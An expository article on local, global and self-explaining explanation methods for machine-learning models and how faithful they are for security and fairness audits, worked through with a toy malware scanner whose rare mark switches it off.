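# Local, global and self-explaining methods for AI models, and whether they are faithful enough for security and fairness audits

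## What an explanation of a model is, and what an auditor wants from it

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, and for most modern models nobody has written down the rule it learned. An explanation describes, in terms a person can follow, why the model gives its outputs. Developers want explanations for debugging. People subject to a decision want them so they can act on it or contest it. Auditors, who check a model on behalf of a regulator, a customer or the company that built it, want them as evidence of flaws that ordinary accuracy tests miss, such as a blind spot in a malware detector or a lending model that penalises one group. Many authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably as names for the field.

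### The model as a function

A model, whatever its internals, is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a score $f(x)$. The input is a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, such as the permissions an Android app requests or the income, debts and postcode on a loan application. The score is a number, such as the probability that a file is malicious. A threshold usually turns the score into a decision. For example, a malware detector might flag files that score above 0.5 and pass the rest.

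A made-up file scanner is small enough to check by hand. It reads three yes-or-no features: whether the file has a macro (a small program embedded in a document), whether it has an obfuscated script (code disguised so that a reader can't easily tell what it does), and whether it carries a certain rare mark, for example an odd string in the metadata. The scanner flags a file if it has a macro AND an obfuscated script, UNLESS it carries the mark. With $m$, $s$ and $r$ for the macro, the script and the rare mark, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, the rule is

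$$f(m, s, r) = m \cdot s \cdot (1 - r).$$

The three features are independent. Half of all files have a macro, half have an obfuscated script, and one in 1,000 carries the mark. The formula doesn't show whether a developer included the mark as a whitelist entry or an attacker inserted it during training. Either way, anyone who knows about the mark can get a malicious file past the scanner by adding it.

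This rule is short enough to understand without an explanation method. That makes it a good test case, because we can compare a method's explanation with the right answer.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for the output on one particular input. A global explanation holds for every input that the model may receive. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, give both notions an exact form for models whose features and outputs are all yes-or-no. A set of features $S$ is a local sufficient reason at $x$ if holding those features at their values in $x$ forces the output, whatever the other features do:

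$$f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

where $(x_S; z_{\bar{S}})$ is the input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all the others from $z$. If the condition holds for every $x$ as well as every $z$, then $S$ is a global sufficient reason. So the whole formal difference is one extra "for every".

If a file has no macro, that is a local sufficient reason for the scanner not to flag it, because no script or mark can trigger a flag without a macro. This explanation is true and complete for that file, but it includes nothing about the exception.

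Many explanations fall between local and global. Setzu's *GLocalX and the Local to Global explanation paradigm* treats locality as a continuum and gives the example of explaining a medical model separately for young and old patients. An explanation that covers only some inputs is a partial explanation, and a local explanation is the narrowest case. An explanation is also partial if it covers only some of the model's internal components, such as a single layer of a neural network.

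Explanations also differ in whether they come from a separate method or from the model itself. A post-hoc method is separate and explains a trained model without changing its predictions. A self-explaining model produces an explanation along with its output. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, describes the usual design of a self-explaining model as a predictor joined to an explanation generator, with both trained together. The generator therefore influences what the predictor learns and can raise or lower its accuracy. An auditor can apply a post-hoc method to a model that somebody else built, but only the developer can decide to build a self-explaining model.

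Explanations also come in several formats. An attribution assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. A rationale is a subset of the features, without numbers. A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, fitted to imitate the original. Some systems write their explanations in ordinary sentences.

With black-box access, a person can only send inputs to the model and see the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the gradients (how the score responds to tiny changes) and the internal activations. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, describe the remote audit of a learning service as the typical black-box case. They point out that black-box methods have to approximate the model's function, while white-box methods can compute on the network directly. Camburu worries that black-box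 methods can pick up correlations between inputs and outputs that don't match the model's inner workings.

Each of these distinctions concerns a different property, so several labels can apply to one method. For example, a method that queries a model many times near one input and fits a small linear model to the outputs is local, post-hoc and black-box. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) survey more than 110 methods for language-processing models. They criticize some taxonomies for listing "example-based", "local" and "global" as alternatives, because "example-based" describes what an explanation consists of and the other two describe its scope.

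### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Earlier work often conflated the two. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge then acts confidently on grounds that had nothing to do with the prediction.

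An explanation can easily be faithful or convincing without being both. Lyu and colleagues give two extreme examples. A printout of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody. An explanation made by asking people which features they would rely on would look entirely convincing but contain no information about the model.

Less contrived cases turn up in security. In all four of the detectors that Warnecke and colleagues examined, features unrelated to security contributed strongly to the predictions. When such a feature tops an explanation, the explanation looks implausible. Lyu and colleagues note that this can happen either because the model really does work in a strange way or because the explanation misdescribes it. An analyst can't tell which from the explanation alone. Analysts will be tempted to blame the explanation method, and may then dismiss a strange but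 faithful explanation, which is often the valuable kind for an auditor.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the highlighting never reflects how the model reached its predictions.

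*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines fidelity as how accurately an interpretable model imitates the black box. It is scored like ordinary accuracy, except that the interpretable model's predictions are compared with the black box's outputs instead of the correct answers. Fidelity applies to explanations that can make predictions, which in practice means surrogates.

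High fidelity doesn't imply faithfulness. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among the features, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race can agree closely with a model that doesn't use it. She argues that COMPAS could ignore race and that ProPublica's surrogate couldn't show otherwise, though she doesn't claim to know that it does. She also objects that a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and someone reading an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong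 ones.

An explanation can also be true of a model but predict little of its behaviour. "The mark switches the scanner off" is exactly right about the scanner, but it is almost useless for predicting the scanner's output because it doesn't cover the 999 files in 1,000 that carry no mark.

Researchers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" loosely. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that authors use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness, and Lyu and colleagues list it as one. Anyone who sees a "faithfulness" of 95% in a vendor's report should check whether it is only an agreement rate.

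A harder disagreement is over what an explanation should be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg take this to be the model's reasoning process, and they find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption, pointing out that different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list through quite different steps. One way around the problem is to define faithfulness by what the output depends on, rather than by the model's internal steps. This definition leaves out how the model reasons, but an auditor who can only send queries can still test for it.

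Even then, Shanklin and colleagues argue, the requirement is ambiguous. Suppose a rationale for one of the scanner's flags consists of the macro alone. Removing the macro removes the flag, so the output depends on it, but a macro by itself isn't enough to produce a flag. Whether the rationale is faithful depends on whether it is meant to give something the flag depends on or something sufficient to produce it, and a bare list of features doesn't specify which.

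The same applies when the explanation comes from the model itself. Rudin argues that inherently interpretable models supply explanations that are faithful to what they compute. Jacovi and Goldberg respond that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that someone has to verify before anyone relies on it. The two positions differ little for a three-line rule list, which an auditor can verify by reading it, but they differ greatly for a neural network with an explanation module attached.

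### The questions audits ask

Some audit questions concern one case:

- Why did the scanner flag this file?
- Why did the lender refuse this loan? (US law obliges lenders to give their principal reasons.)
- Would this job applicant have got through if one detail on the form had been different?

Others concern every case:

- Does any input, or any small addition to an input, switch the detector off?
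- Does the model ever use a protected attribute such as race or sex, directly or through a stand-in?

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines precisely what it means for a model to ever be sensitive to a feature. In its set-up, a company keeps its model confidential. The auditor sends inputs, and the company returns the model's output and an explanation for each. Two inputs that differ in only one feature form a responsive pair if the model's outputs for them differ. The model is sensitive to that feature if at least one responsive pair exists anywhere. One of the paper's examples is a home zip code that acts as a proxy for race in loan decisions.

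Bassan and colleagues call a feature globally redundant if removing it from any sufficient reason, at any input, still leaves a sufficient reason. They suggest that protected attributes should meet this condition. A yes-or-no feature is globally redundant exactly when it has no responsive pair, so a single pair is enough to fail. A model that passes for race may still use zip code as a stand-in, so the auditor has to repeat the test for every stand-in she suspects.

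An auditor can't learn everything they might want to know about a model by querying it. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that agree on every input must also agree on the property. Sensitivity to a feature is testable, but whether a network internally encodes an applicant's race is not, because two networks with identical outputs could differ on it. Lyu and colleagues add that a model can encode a fact without using it, since language models carry information that plays no part in their predictions.

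Auditors are badly placed to answer questions about every case. According to Setzu, developers have full access to the model, end users want to understand single decisions, and auditors want global understanding but have only local access or none.

### Why one case does not settle every case

A single case can disprove a claim about every case. If changing only the zip code reverses one refusal, the model is sensitive to zip code, however many other decisions stay the same. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies this principle in a proposed audit for hiring software. For each decision, the audit neutralises the features that act as proxies for protected attributes, queries the model again and raises a flag if the outcome changes. This takes two queries per decision, and every flag comes with a concrete example of the effect. According to the paper,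 the lack of a flag doesn't guarantee that a decision is free of such influence, because the audit detects only the proxies that someone has listed.

A run of clean cases is much weaker evidence. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all pairs is responsive. An auditor who tries $n$ random pairs misses every responsive one with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so keeping that risk below $\delta$ takes roughly $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ pairs, as Yadav and colleagues show for random testing. If one pair in 10,000 is responsive and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing the effect, she needs about 30,000 pairs. She needs more if the effect is rarer or if somebody hid it on purpose.

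Testing a model by changing its inputs is easier when the auditor knows what to vary. An auditor who suspects the scanner's mark can add it to any flagged file and see the flag disappear, but one who has never heard of the mark must wait for a marked file that the scanner would otherwise have flagged. The scanner has only eight possible inputs, so an auditor could check them all. The PDF malware detector that Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt reads 135 yes-or-no features, which allows more than $10^{40}$ combinations, too many to check.

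Merging local explanations has the same problem. Bassan and colleagues define a contrastive reason at an input as a set of features whose change can flip the output there. They prove that any global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason at every input. If a feature can flip the output only in a region of the input space that the auditor never sampled, the merged explanation may well omit it, even though each local explanation in it was correct.

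Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend this argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. Suppose the auditor knows only that the model belongs to some broad class of functions. The output at one input rules out functions that would have given a different output, and the explanation rules out those that would have received a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining functions form a less complex class than before, where complexity is roughly how well the class can fit random labels. Under weak assumptions, several popular kinds of explanation fail this test. For example, the gradient of a differentiable function fixes the slope at one point, but the function can still bend in any way elsewhere.

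They conclude that such explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation holds across a whole neighbourhood of the input. That seems too strong for questions about a single case. An applicant who learns that a slightly higher income would have reversed her refusal has learned something true about her own application, which is consistent with the theorem, but she can't infer anything about the next applicant from it.

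The inference is valid if the auditor has a strong enough guarantee about the model. Yadav and colleagues show that if the auditor knows the model is a linear classifier, one truthful counterfactual (the nearest input with a different output) is enough to tell whether a feature affects the output for any input. The step from an input to its counterfactual runs parallel to the model's weights, so a feature that doesn't change has a weight of zero for every input. One query then replaces the 30,000 pairs. An auditor seldom has such a guarantee for a neural network.

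Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing, because any explanation simplifies and will therefore be wrong somewhere. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs. This is sensible for questions about a single case, but it helps less with a hidden exception, because the few inputs where the explanation doesn't match the model may be the ones the auditor is looking for.

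## Explaining a single decision

Most methods for explaining one decision produce an attribution, a list of numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method builds in a choice, such as what to compare the input with or which altered inputs count as nearby, and that the numbers mean little unless whoever reports them also states that choice.

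Warnecke and colleagues compared six popular methods on security models. Gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation need white-box access, while LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need only black-box access.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

White-box methods need a network to work on, so suppose a developer has built the scanner as a single artificial neuron:

$$f(m, s, r) = \max(0,\; m + s - 2r - 1).$$

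Like the original rule, the neuron outputs 1 for a file with a macro and a script but no mark, and 0 for the other seven possible files.

The simplest attribution is the gradient,

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures how fast the score changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every feature. For a file with a macro and a script but no mark, the gradients are 1, 1 and −2. The −2 is a real clue to the exception, and it comes from a file that doesn't even carry the mark.

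The clue depends on how the neuron behaves between 0 and 1, where no real file lies. An attacker could replace $2r$ in the formula with $2\max(0, 2r - 1)$ without changing the score of any of the eight files. But $r$ would then have no effect until it passed one half, so its gradient on an unmarked file would be 0, and an auditor who relied on gradients would not detect the mark.

Gradients can also fail without an attacker. When a detector is very confident, its score has often levelled off, so small changes to the features barely affect it. Even the features responsible for the score then get gradients near zero.

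Integrated gradients deal with this levelling-off by adding up the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the total change in the score along the line is the sum of the changes due to each feature.

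With the flagged file as the input and a reference input that has no macro, script or mark, the line runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha, 0)$. The neuron's output stays at 0 until $\alpha = 1/2$, then rises with a gradient of 1 for the macro and 1 for the script, so each gets 1/2. The mark gets 0, even though its gradient is −2 along the second half of the line, because the formula multiplies that gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, which is 0 when neither the file nor the reference input has the mark. Any feature with the same value in the input and the reference input gets 0, however strongly the model responds to it.

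The choice of reference input therefore matters most. Common choices are all zeros, the average input, or random draws from the training data, with the results averaged. Zeros are convenient but often an odd reference. In an image, zero means black, so a black pixel gets no credit even if the model responded to its blackness.

For a marked file with a macro and a script, the line runs through $(\alpha, \alpha, \alpha)$, where the value inside the neuron is always −1, so the gradient is zero along the whole line and all three features get 0. These attributions satisfy completeness, since both endpoints score 0, but they don't reflect the exception. If the developer had coded the scanner as the product $m \cdot s \cdot (1-r)$, the same calculation would give 1/6, 1/6 and −1/3. The two versions give every possible file the same score, but integrated gradients guarantee equal attributions only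 for models that also give the same scores to the fractional inputs between real files.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no reference input. It starts with the score as the output's "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time, keeping the total the same at every layer. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it:

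$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to neuron $j$. At the bottom layer, the relevances are the attributions.

For the flagged file, the macro and the script each contribute 1 to the neuron and the absent mark contributes 0, so LRP also gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The marked file scores 0, so there is no relevance to divide and every feature gets 0. This is a drawback in an audit for missed malware, because malware is missed when its score is low.

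Starting from the value inside the neuron, −1, doesn't help, because the three contributions are then 1, 1 and −2, which sum to zero, and the formula divides by that sum. Warnecke and colleagues used a variant called $\epsilon$-LRP, which avoids dividing by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator, but here it would produce very large attributions. Other variants boost the positive contributions. The choice of rule affects LRP's results much as the choice of reference input affects integrated gradients.

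### LIME

LIME treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of the input with randomly chosen features set to 0, queries the model on each copy and fits a linear model $g$ to the results:

$$\min_{g} \sum_{i=1}^{l} \pi_x(\tilde{x}_i)\,\big(f(\tilde{x}_i) - g(\tilde{x}_i)\big)^2.$$

Here $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_l$ are the altered copies, and the weight $\pi_x$ is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution.

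The flagged file has only four distinct copies, with or without the macro and with or without the script, and the scanner flags only the unaltered one. If LIME weights all four equally, the best fit is $g = -\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 m + \tfrac12 s$. This surrogate gives the original file 3/4 instead of 1, so LIME doesn't satisfy completeness.

The result depends heavily on the neighbourhood, which is set by how quickly the weights fall with distance. If each removed feature cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, both coefficients rise from 0.5 to 0.8, even though the scanner and the file are the same.

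Maratea and Ferone (2021), in *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models*, list further problems with LIME. It samples its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Someone also has to choose the features used in the explanation, and may prefer features that look credible to ones that are faithful. LIME is also least reliable near the boundary between two decisions, where people most want an explanation.

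For finding a hidden exception, how LIME samples matters even more than the neighbourhood it samples from. LIME makes copies of a file by setting features to 0, which can remove a mark but can't add one. If the file is unmarked, LIME can't reveal an exception for marked files, however many copies it makes.

### SHAP and Shapley values

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the features. The value $v(S)$ of a group of features $S$ is the model's score when only those features are present and the rest take their values from a reference input:

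$$v(S) = f(x_S; x'_{\bar{S}}).$$

A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when the features join one at a time, over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

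Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that only this formula meets four conditions:

- The values add up to the whole payoff, which is completeness again.
- Two interchangeable players get the same value.
- A player who never changes the payoff gets zero.
- The values are linear: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's value is the sum of their values in those two.

For the flagged file, with the all-absent reference input, neither the macro nor the script changes the model's output alone, so whichever is added second contributes the full 1. Each is added after the other in half of the orders, so the macro and the script each get 1/2 and the third feature gets 0.

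For a file with all three features, the score changes in only two of the six possible orders, the ones where the mark is added last. In those two orders, the later of the macro and the script raises the score by 1, and the mark then lowers it by 1. The macro and the script therefore get 1/6 each, and the mark gets −2/6, or −1/3. The three values sum to 0, which is the score of the marked file.

Linearity gives the same answer faster. The rule $m \cdot s \cdot (1-r)$ equals $ms - msr$. The credit for each product divides equally among its factors, so $ms$ gives the macro and the script 1/2 each, and $-msr$ subtracts 1/3 from each of the three features. The proof that the formula is unique also breaks any value function into terms like these.

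So with this reference input, Shapley values reveal the exception only to an auditor who already has a marked file that also contains a macro and a script. One file in 4,000 fits this description. On an unmarked file, the attributions are identical to those of a scanner with no exception.

Computing Shapley values exactly takes up to $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP, the general black-box version of SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, but gives each group $S$ the weight

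$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full group, so the linear model must match the real one exactly on those two. With every group included, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP samples a small fraction of the groups, which adds some error. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly without sampling.

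### What a change of reference input does

Each row below gives the Shapley values for the same scanner and the same flagged file, which has a macro and a script but no mark. Only the reference input changes.

| Reference input | Macro | Script | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| All absent | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Macro only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mark only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Macro, script and mark | 0 | 0 | 1 |
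| Average over random files | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.0006 |

All of these are correct, because each set of numbers explains a different comparison. With the macro-only reference input, they explain why this file scores higher than a file with just a macro, and the script accounts for the whole difference. With the reference input that has all three features, they explain why this file gets flagged when an otherwise identical marked file doesn't. Sarpong and Commey work through a similar example with two features multiplied together and conclude that each answer is valid for its own comparison.

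An auditor who suspects the mark can therefore expose it on any flagged file by using a reference input that carries it. Without that suspicion, an auditor will probably use a standard setting, such as averaging over random files, which looks the fairest but gives the mark only 0.0006. Most people would round that to zero. Even this figure assumes a perfect average. A random sample of 100 files has about a 90% chance of containing no marked file, in which case the mark gets exactly 0.

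When features are correlated, the scores also depend on what "absent" means. Suppose a lender's model returns 1 for high income and 0 for low income and ignores the postcode. Half of all applicants have a high income, and they are exactly the ones who live in a wealthy postcode. For one of these applicants, a method that fills in absent features independently of the ones present gives income 1/2 and the postcode 0. A method that draws absent features from applicants who match on the features present gives each 1/4, because the postcode reveals the income.

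The matching version would give a false alarm to an auditor who wanted to know whether the model uses postcodes. The independent version's weakness is that it queries the model about high earners in poor postcodes. No such applicants exist in this data, so training did not shape the model's output for them. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which version to prefer. The independent version seems clearly better for checking what a model uses, while the matching version is a closer fit for checking which neighbourhoods its refusals fall on.

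### LEMNA

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed *LEMNA*, a black-box method for explaining security models. They object that LIME assumes the decision boundary near the input is roughly a straight line and that features act independently. Neither assumption suits a network that processes machine code, where a byte's meaning depends on the bytes around it.

LEMNA replaces LIME's single linear model with a weighted mixture of $K$ linear models:

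$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,(\beta_k \cdot x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \text{subject to } \sum_{j=2}^{d} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S \text{ for each } k.$$

The $\pi_k$ are the mixture weights, the $\epsilon_k$ are noise terms and $\beta_{kj}$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ in the $k$-th linear model. The constraint, known as a fused lasso, limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features can differ, so they tend to enter the explanation as a group. Fitting alternates between assigning altered copies of the input to linear models and refitting each model to its copies. LEMNA then picks the linear model that best approximates the boundary near the input and ranks the features by its coefficients.

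Guo and colleagues used 500 altered copies and six linear models, and one explanation took about ten seconds. They set $S$ to 0.0001 for machine code. For PDF files, whose features are not strongly connected to their neighbours in the list, they set it to 10,000, which is so loose that it hardly constrains the fit. In one example, a network classified a byte as the start of a function, and LEMNA identified the byte just before it as the main reason.

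They report that LEMNA isn't sensitive to these settings. The sampling is a more serious limitation for an auditor. Like LIME, LEMNA makes its copies by blanking out random features of the input. It never adds a mark that the file lacks, so the copies contain no evidence about the mark's coefficient. If the mark sits next to the script in the feature list, the tight setting forces its coefficient to nearly match the script's, which is positive. The explanation would then list the mark as a reason to flag files, when it actually prevents flags. The loose setting avoids this error but leaves the coefficient undetermined.

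### Counterfactuals and anchors

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that changes the decision:

$$\min_{x^*} \; \text{dist}(x, x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x^*) \neq f(x).$$

The scanner's flagged file has three equally small counterfactuals: remove the macro, remove the script, or add the mark. A search that can add features can therefore find the exception from an ordinary file, which none of the three black-box attribution methods does with its usual way of removing features. The result depends on how the search measures distance and which changes it allows. A search that only removes features would also fail to find the exception, and one that returns a single counterfactual might return one of the two removals instead. Trying every change soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows, so real searches take shortcuts.

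An anchor is a rule that holds the decision in place with high probability. It consists of a set of features $A$ such that

$$P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_A = x_A\big) \ge \tau,$$

where $z$ is a random input and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 95%. This relaxes the local sufficient reason from "for every input" to "for most inputs". For the flagged file, "macro and script" is an anchor with a precision of 99.9%. The exception disappears into the remaining 0.1%. Only a threshold above 99.9% would force the rule to include the absence of the mark.

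Attributions and sufficient sets of features can disagree even when both are exact. The only sufficient reason for flagging this file is "macro, script and no mark", yet the Shapley value of the mark is 0 when the reference input has all features absent. Camburu points out more generally that one prediction can have several correct explanations in terms of its features, and that different families of methods look for different ones, although this difference is not stated. She adds that sometimes neither kind of explanation gives a complete view of the decision.

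Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Agreement between two methods can also inspire too much trust in an attribution. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the standard conditions on attributions tend to force similar results. Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy completeness and linearity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods.

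### The impossibility theorem

Attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity can be useless for questions about how a model behaves near an input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves this for models with continuous inputs. The proof also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, meaning roughly that its output can bend often enough between one input and another. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

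The theorem covers questions about local behaviour, such as whether raising a feature would improve the applicant's score (recourse), or whether the model responds to a feature at all near this input. Auditors ask the second question about features that ought to be irrelevant.

An example with income as the only feature shows why attributions can't be used to answer these questions. The reference income is 30,000, which scores 0.3, and an applicant with an income of 50,000 scores 0.4. By completeness, the attribution for income must be 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Suppose two models both give these scores, but the score keeps rising above 50,000 in model A, while in model B it peaks just below 50,000 and then falls. More income would raise the applicant's score under A and lower it under B, but her attribution is 0.1 under both.

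Any procedure that infers the direction from the attribution outputs "rising" with the same probability $p$ for both models. It is therefore right about A with probability $p$ and right about B with probability $1 - p$. These always add up to 1, just as they would for a coin toss.

Because of linearity, the same problem arises in models with many features. When a model adds up a separate function of each feature, integrated gradients and SHAP give each feature the change in its own function between the reference input and the input. The attribution doesn't depend on whether that function rises or falls near the input. A feature can therefore have a large attribution even though the model is flat around the applicant, because the score changed closer to the reference input, or zero attribution even though the model responds strongly to it nearby.

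The theorem doesn't formally apply to the scanner, because its features are yes-or-no, but the same failure occurs. With a reference input in which every feature is absent, the scanner and a version without the exception give identical Shapley values on every unmarked file. Yet adding the mark to a flagged file would clear it under the original scanner but not under the version without the exception.

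The result concerns the problems that follow when an attribution method satisfies a small set of conditions, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. Sarpong and Commey wrongly describe it as proving that no method can satisfy these reasonable conditions all at once, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that attributions *can* be no better than guessing, because the model class contains pairs like A and B. How often such pairs matter in practice has to be measured. For a linear model, attributions reveal the direction of each effect. A developer debugging her own model might reasonably hope that it is well-behaved near most inputs, but a security auditor can't, because an attacker may have chosen the model's behaviour.

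*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for functions with a single group of correlated features, which are far simpler than the theorem requires. It also shows that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail. The scanner illustrates the problem. An attribution of "1/2 for the macro and 1/2 for the script" would suit a model in which each adds half a point on its own, but the scanner needs both. Giving the pair a single score of 1 would be closer to the truth.

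### Starting from the question

The theorem applies only to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, and an auditor doesn't have to use one. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that she should decide what she wants to know and use a method that measures it.

The gradient, for instance, doesn't satisfy completeness. At an income of 50,000 it is positive for model A and negative for model B, which is enough to tell whether slightly more income would help. It is reliable only for small enough changes, since the score may change direction beyond them. For a larger change, the auditor can query the model at 51,000, 52,000 and so on, up to the largest raise she cares about. These queries need only black-box access and are a clear suggestion about where to go next, so the criticism in *Sum-of-Parts* that the impossibility theorem comes without such suggestions seems unfair.

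This reply is convincing for questions about a named feature, where no attribution could improve on a direct query. But people often turn to attributions because they have no feature in mind and hope the list will suggest one. Attributions can still be useful for that, as long as the auditor treats a high number as a reason to test that feature with queries and doesn't treat a zero as ruling a feature out.

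Stating the question can also be difficult, especially for language models that generate text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that the impossibility theorem presumes a fixed task, and examines what fixing the task involves for these models. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. An auditor who removes a sentence from the prompt to measure its effect on the answer can hold the rest of the answer fixed or let the model write a new one. Some models also send each token through a few of many specialist subnetworks, and the auditor can hold that routing fixed or let it change. These choices can lead to different attributions for the same prompt and answer, so a report on a language model has to state what was held fixed as well as which reference input was used.

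## Describing a model's behaviour as a whole

Most global methods run a model on a large set of inputs and summarise the results, usually by averaging. An average weights each kind of behaviour by how often it occurs, so it is useful to a developer who wants to know what her model mostly does. It is less useful to an auditor, because the scanner's exception changes the output for only one file in 4,000 and so barely affects the average.

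### Surrogate trees and rule lists

To build a surrogate, an auditor runs the model on a set of inputs $X$, records the outputs and trains a simple model $g$ to reproduce them. The simple model is usually a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, or a list of if-then rules. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the original:

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}[g(x) = f(x)],$$

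where the bracket counts 1 for an agreement and 0 for a disagreement.

The obvious surrogate for the scanner is "flag a file if it has a macro AND a script". It disagrees with the scanner only on files that have a macro, a script and the mark, which make up

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{1}{1000} = \tfrac{1}{4000} = 0.025\%$$

of all files. Its fidelity is therefore 99.975%. A third question, about the mark, would raise this to 100%, but software that keeps trees small will usually leave out a question that gains so little. A vendor could truthfully report 99.975% fidelity for a surrogate that omits the one fact an attacker needs.

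Fidelity also depends on which files the auditor uses. Suppose attackers learn about the mark and add it to every file that has a macro and a script. The surrogate now disagrees with the scanner on all of those files, so its fidelity drops to 75%, although neither the scanner nor the surrogate has changed. High average fidelity can't rule out rare behaviour, because a score of 99.975% is compatible with any behaviour on the other 0.025% of inputs, which may be exactly the ones an attacker will send.

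Surrogates for real models often do much worse. In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) explained a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. A surrogate tree with 20 rules agreed with the model on 88% of reviews when the features were the 10 most common words, and on 76% when they were the 10,000 most common. Random rules agreed on about half. A logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, agreed on at least 99%.

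One study concludes that explanations made of feature weights have higher fidelity than those made of rules. But the model it explained was a support vector classifier with a linear kernel, which also adds up a weight for each word, so a weighted sum was bound to imitate it well. The ranking might be quite different for a model built from trees.

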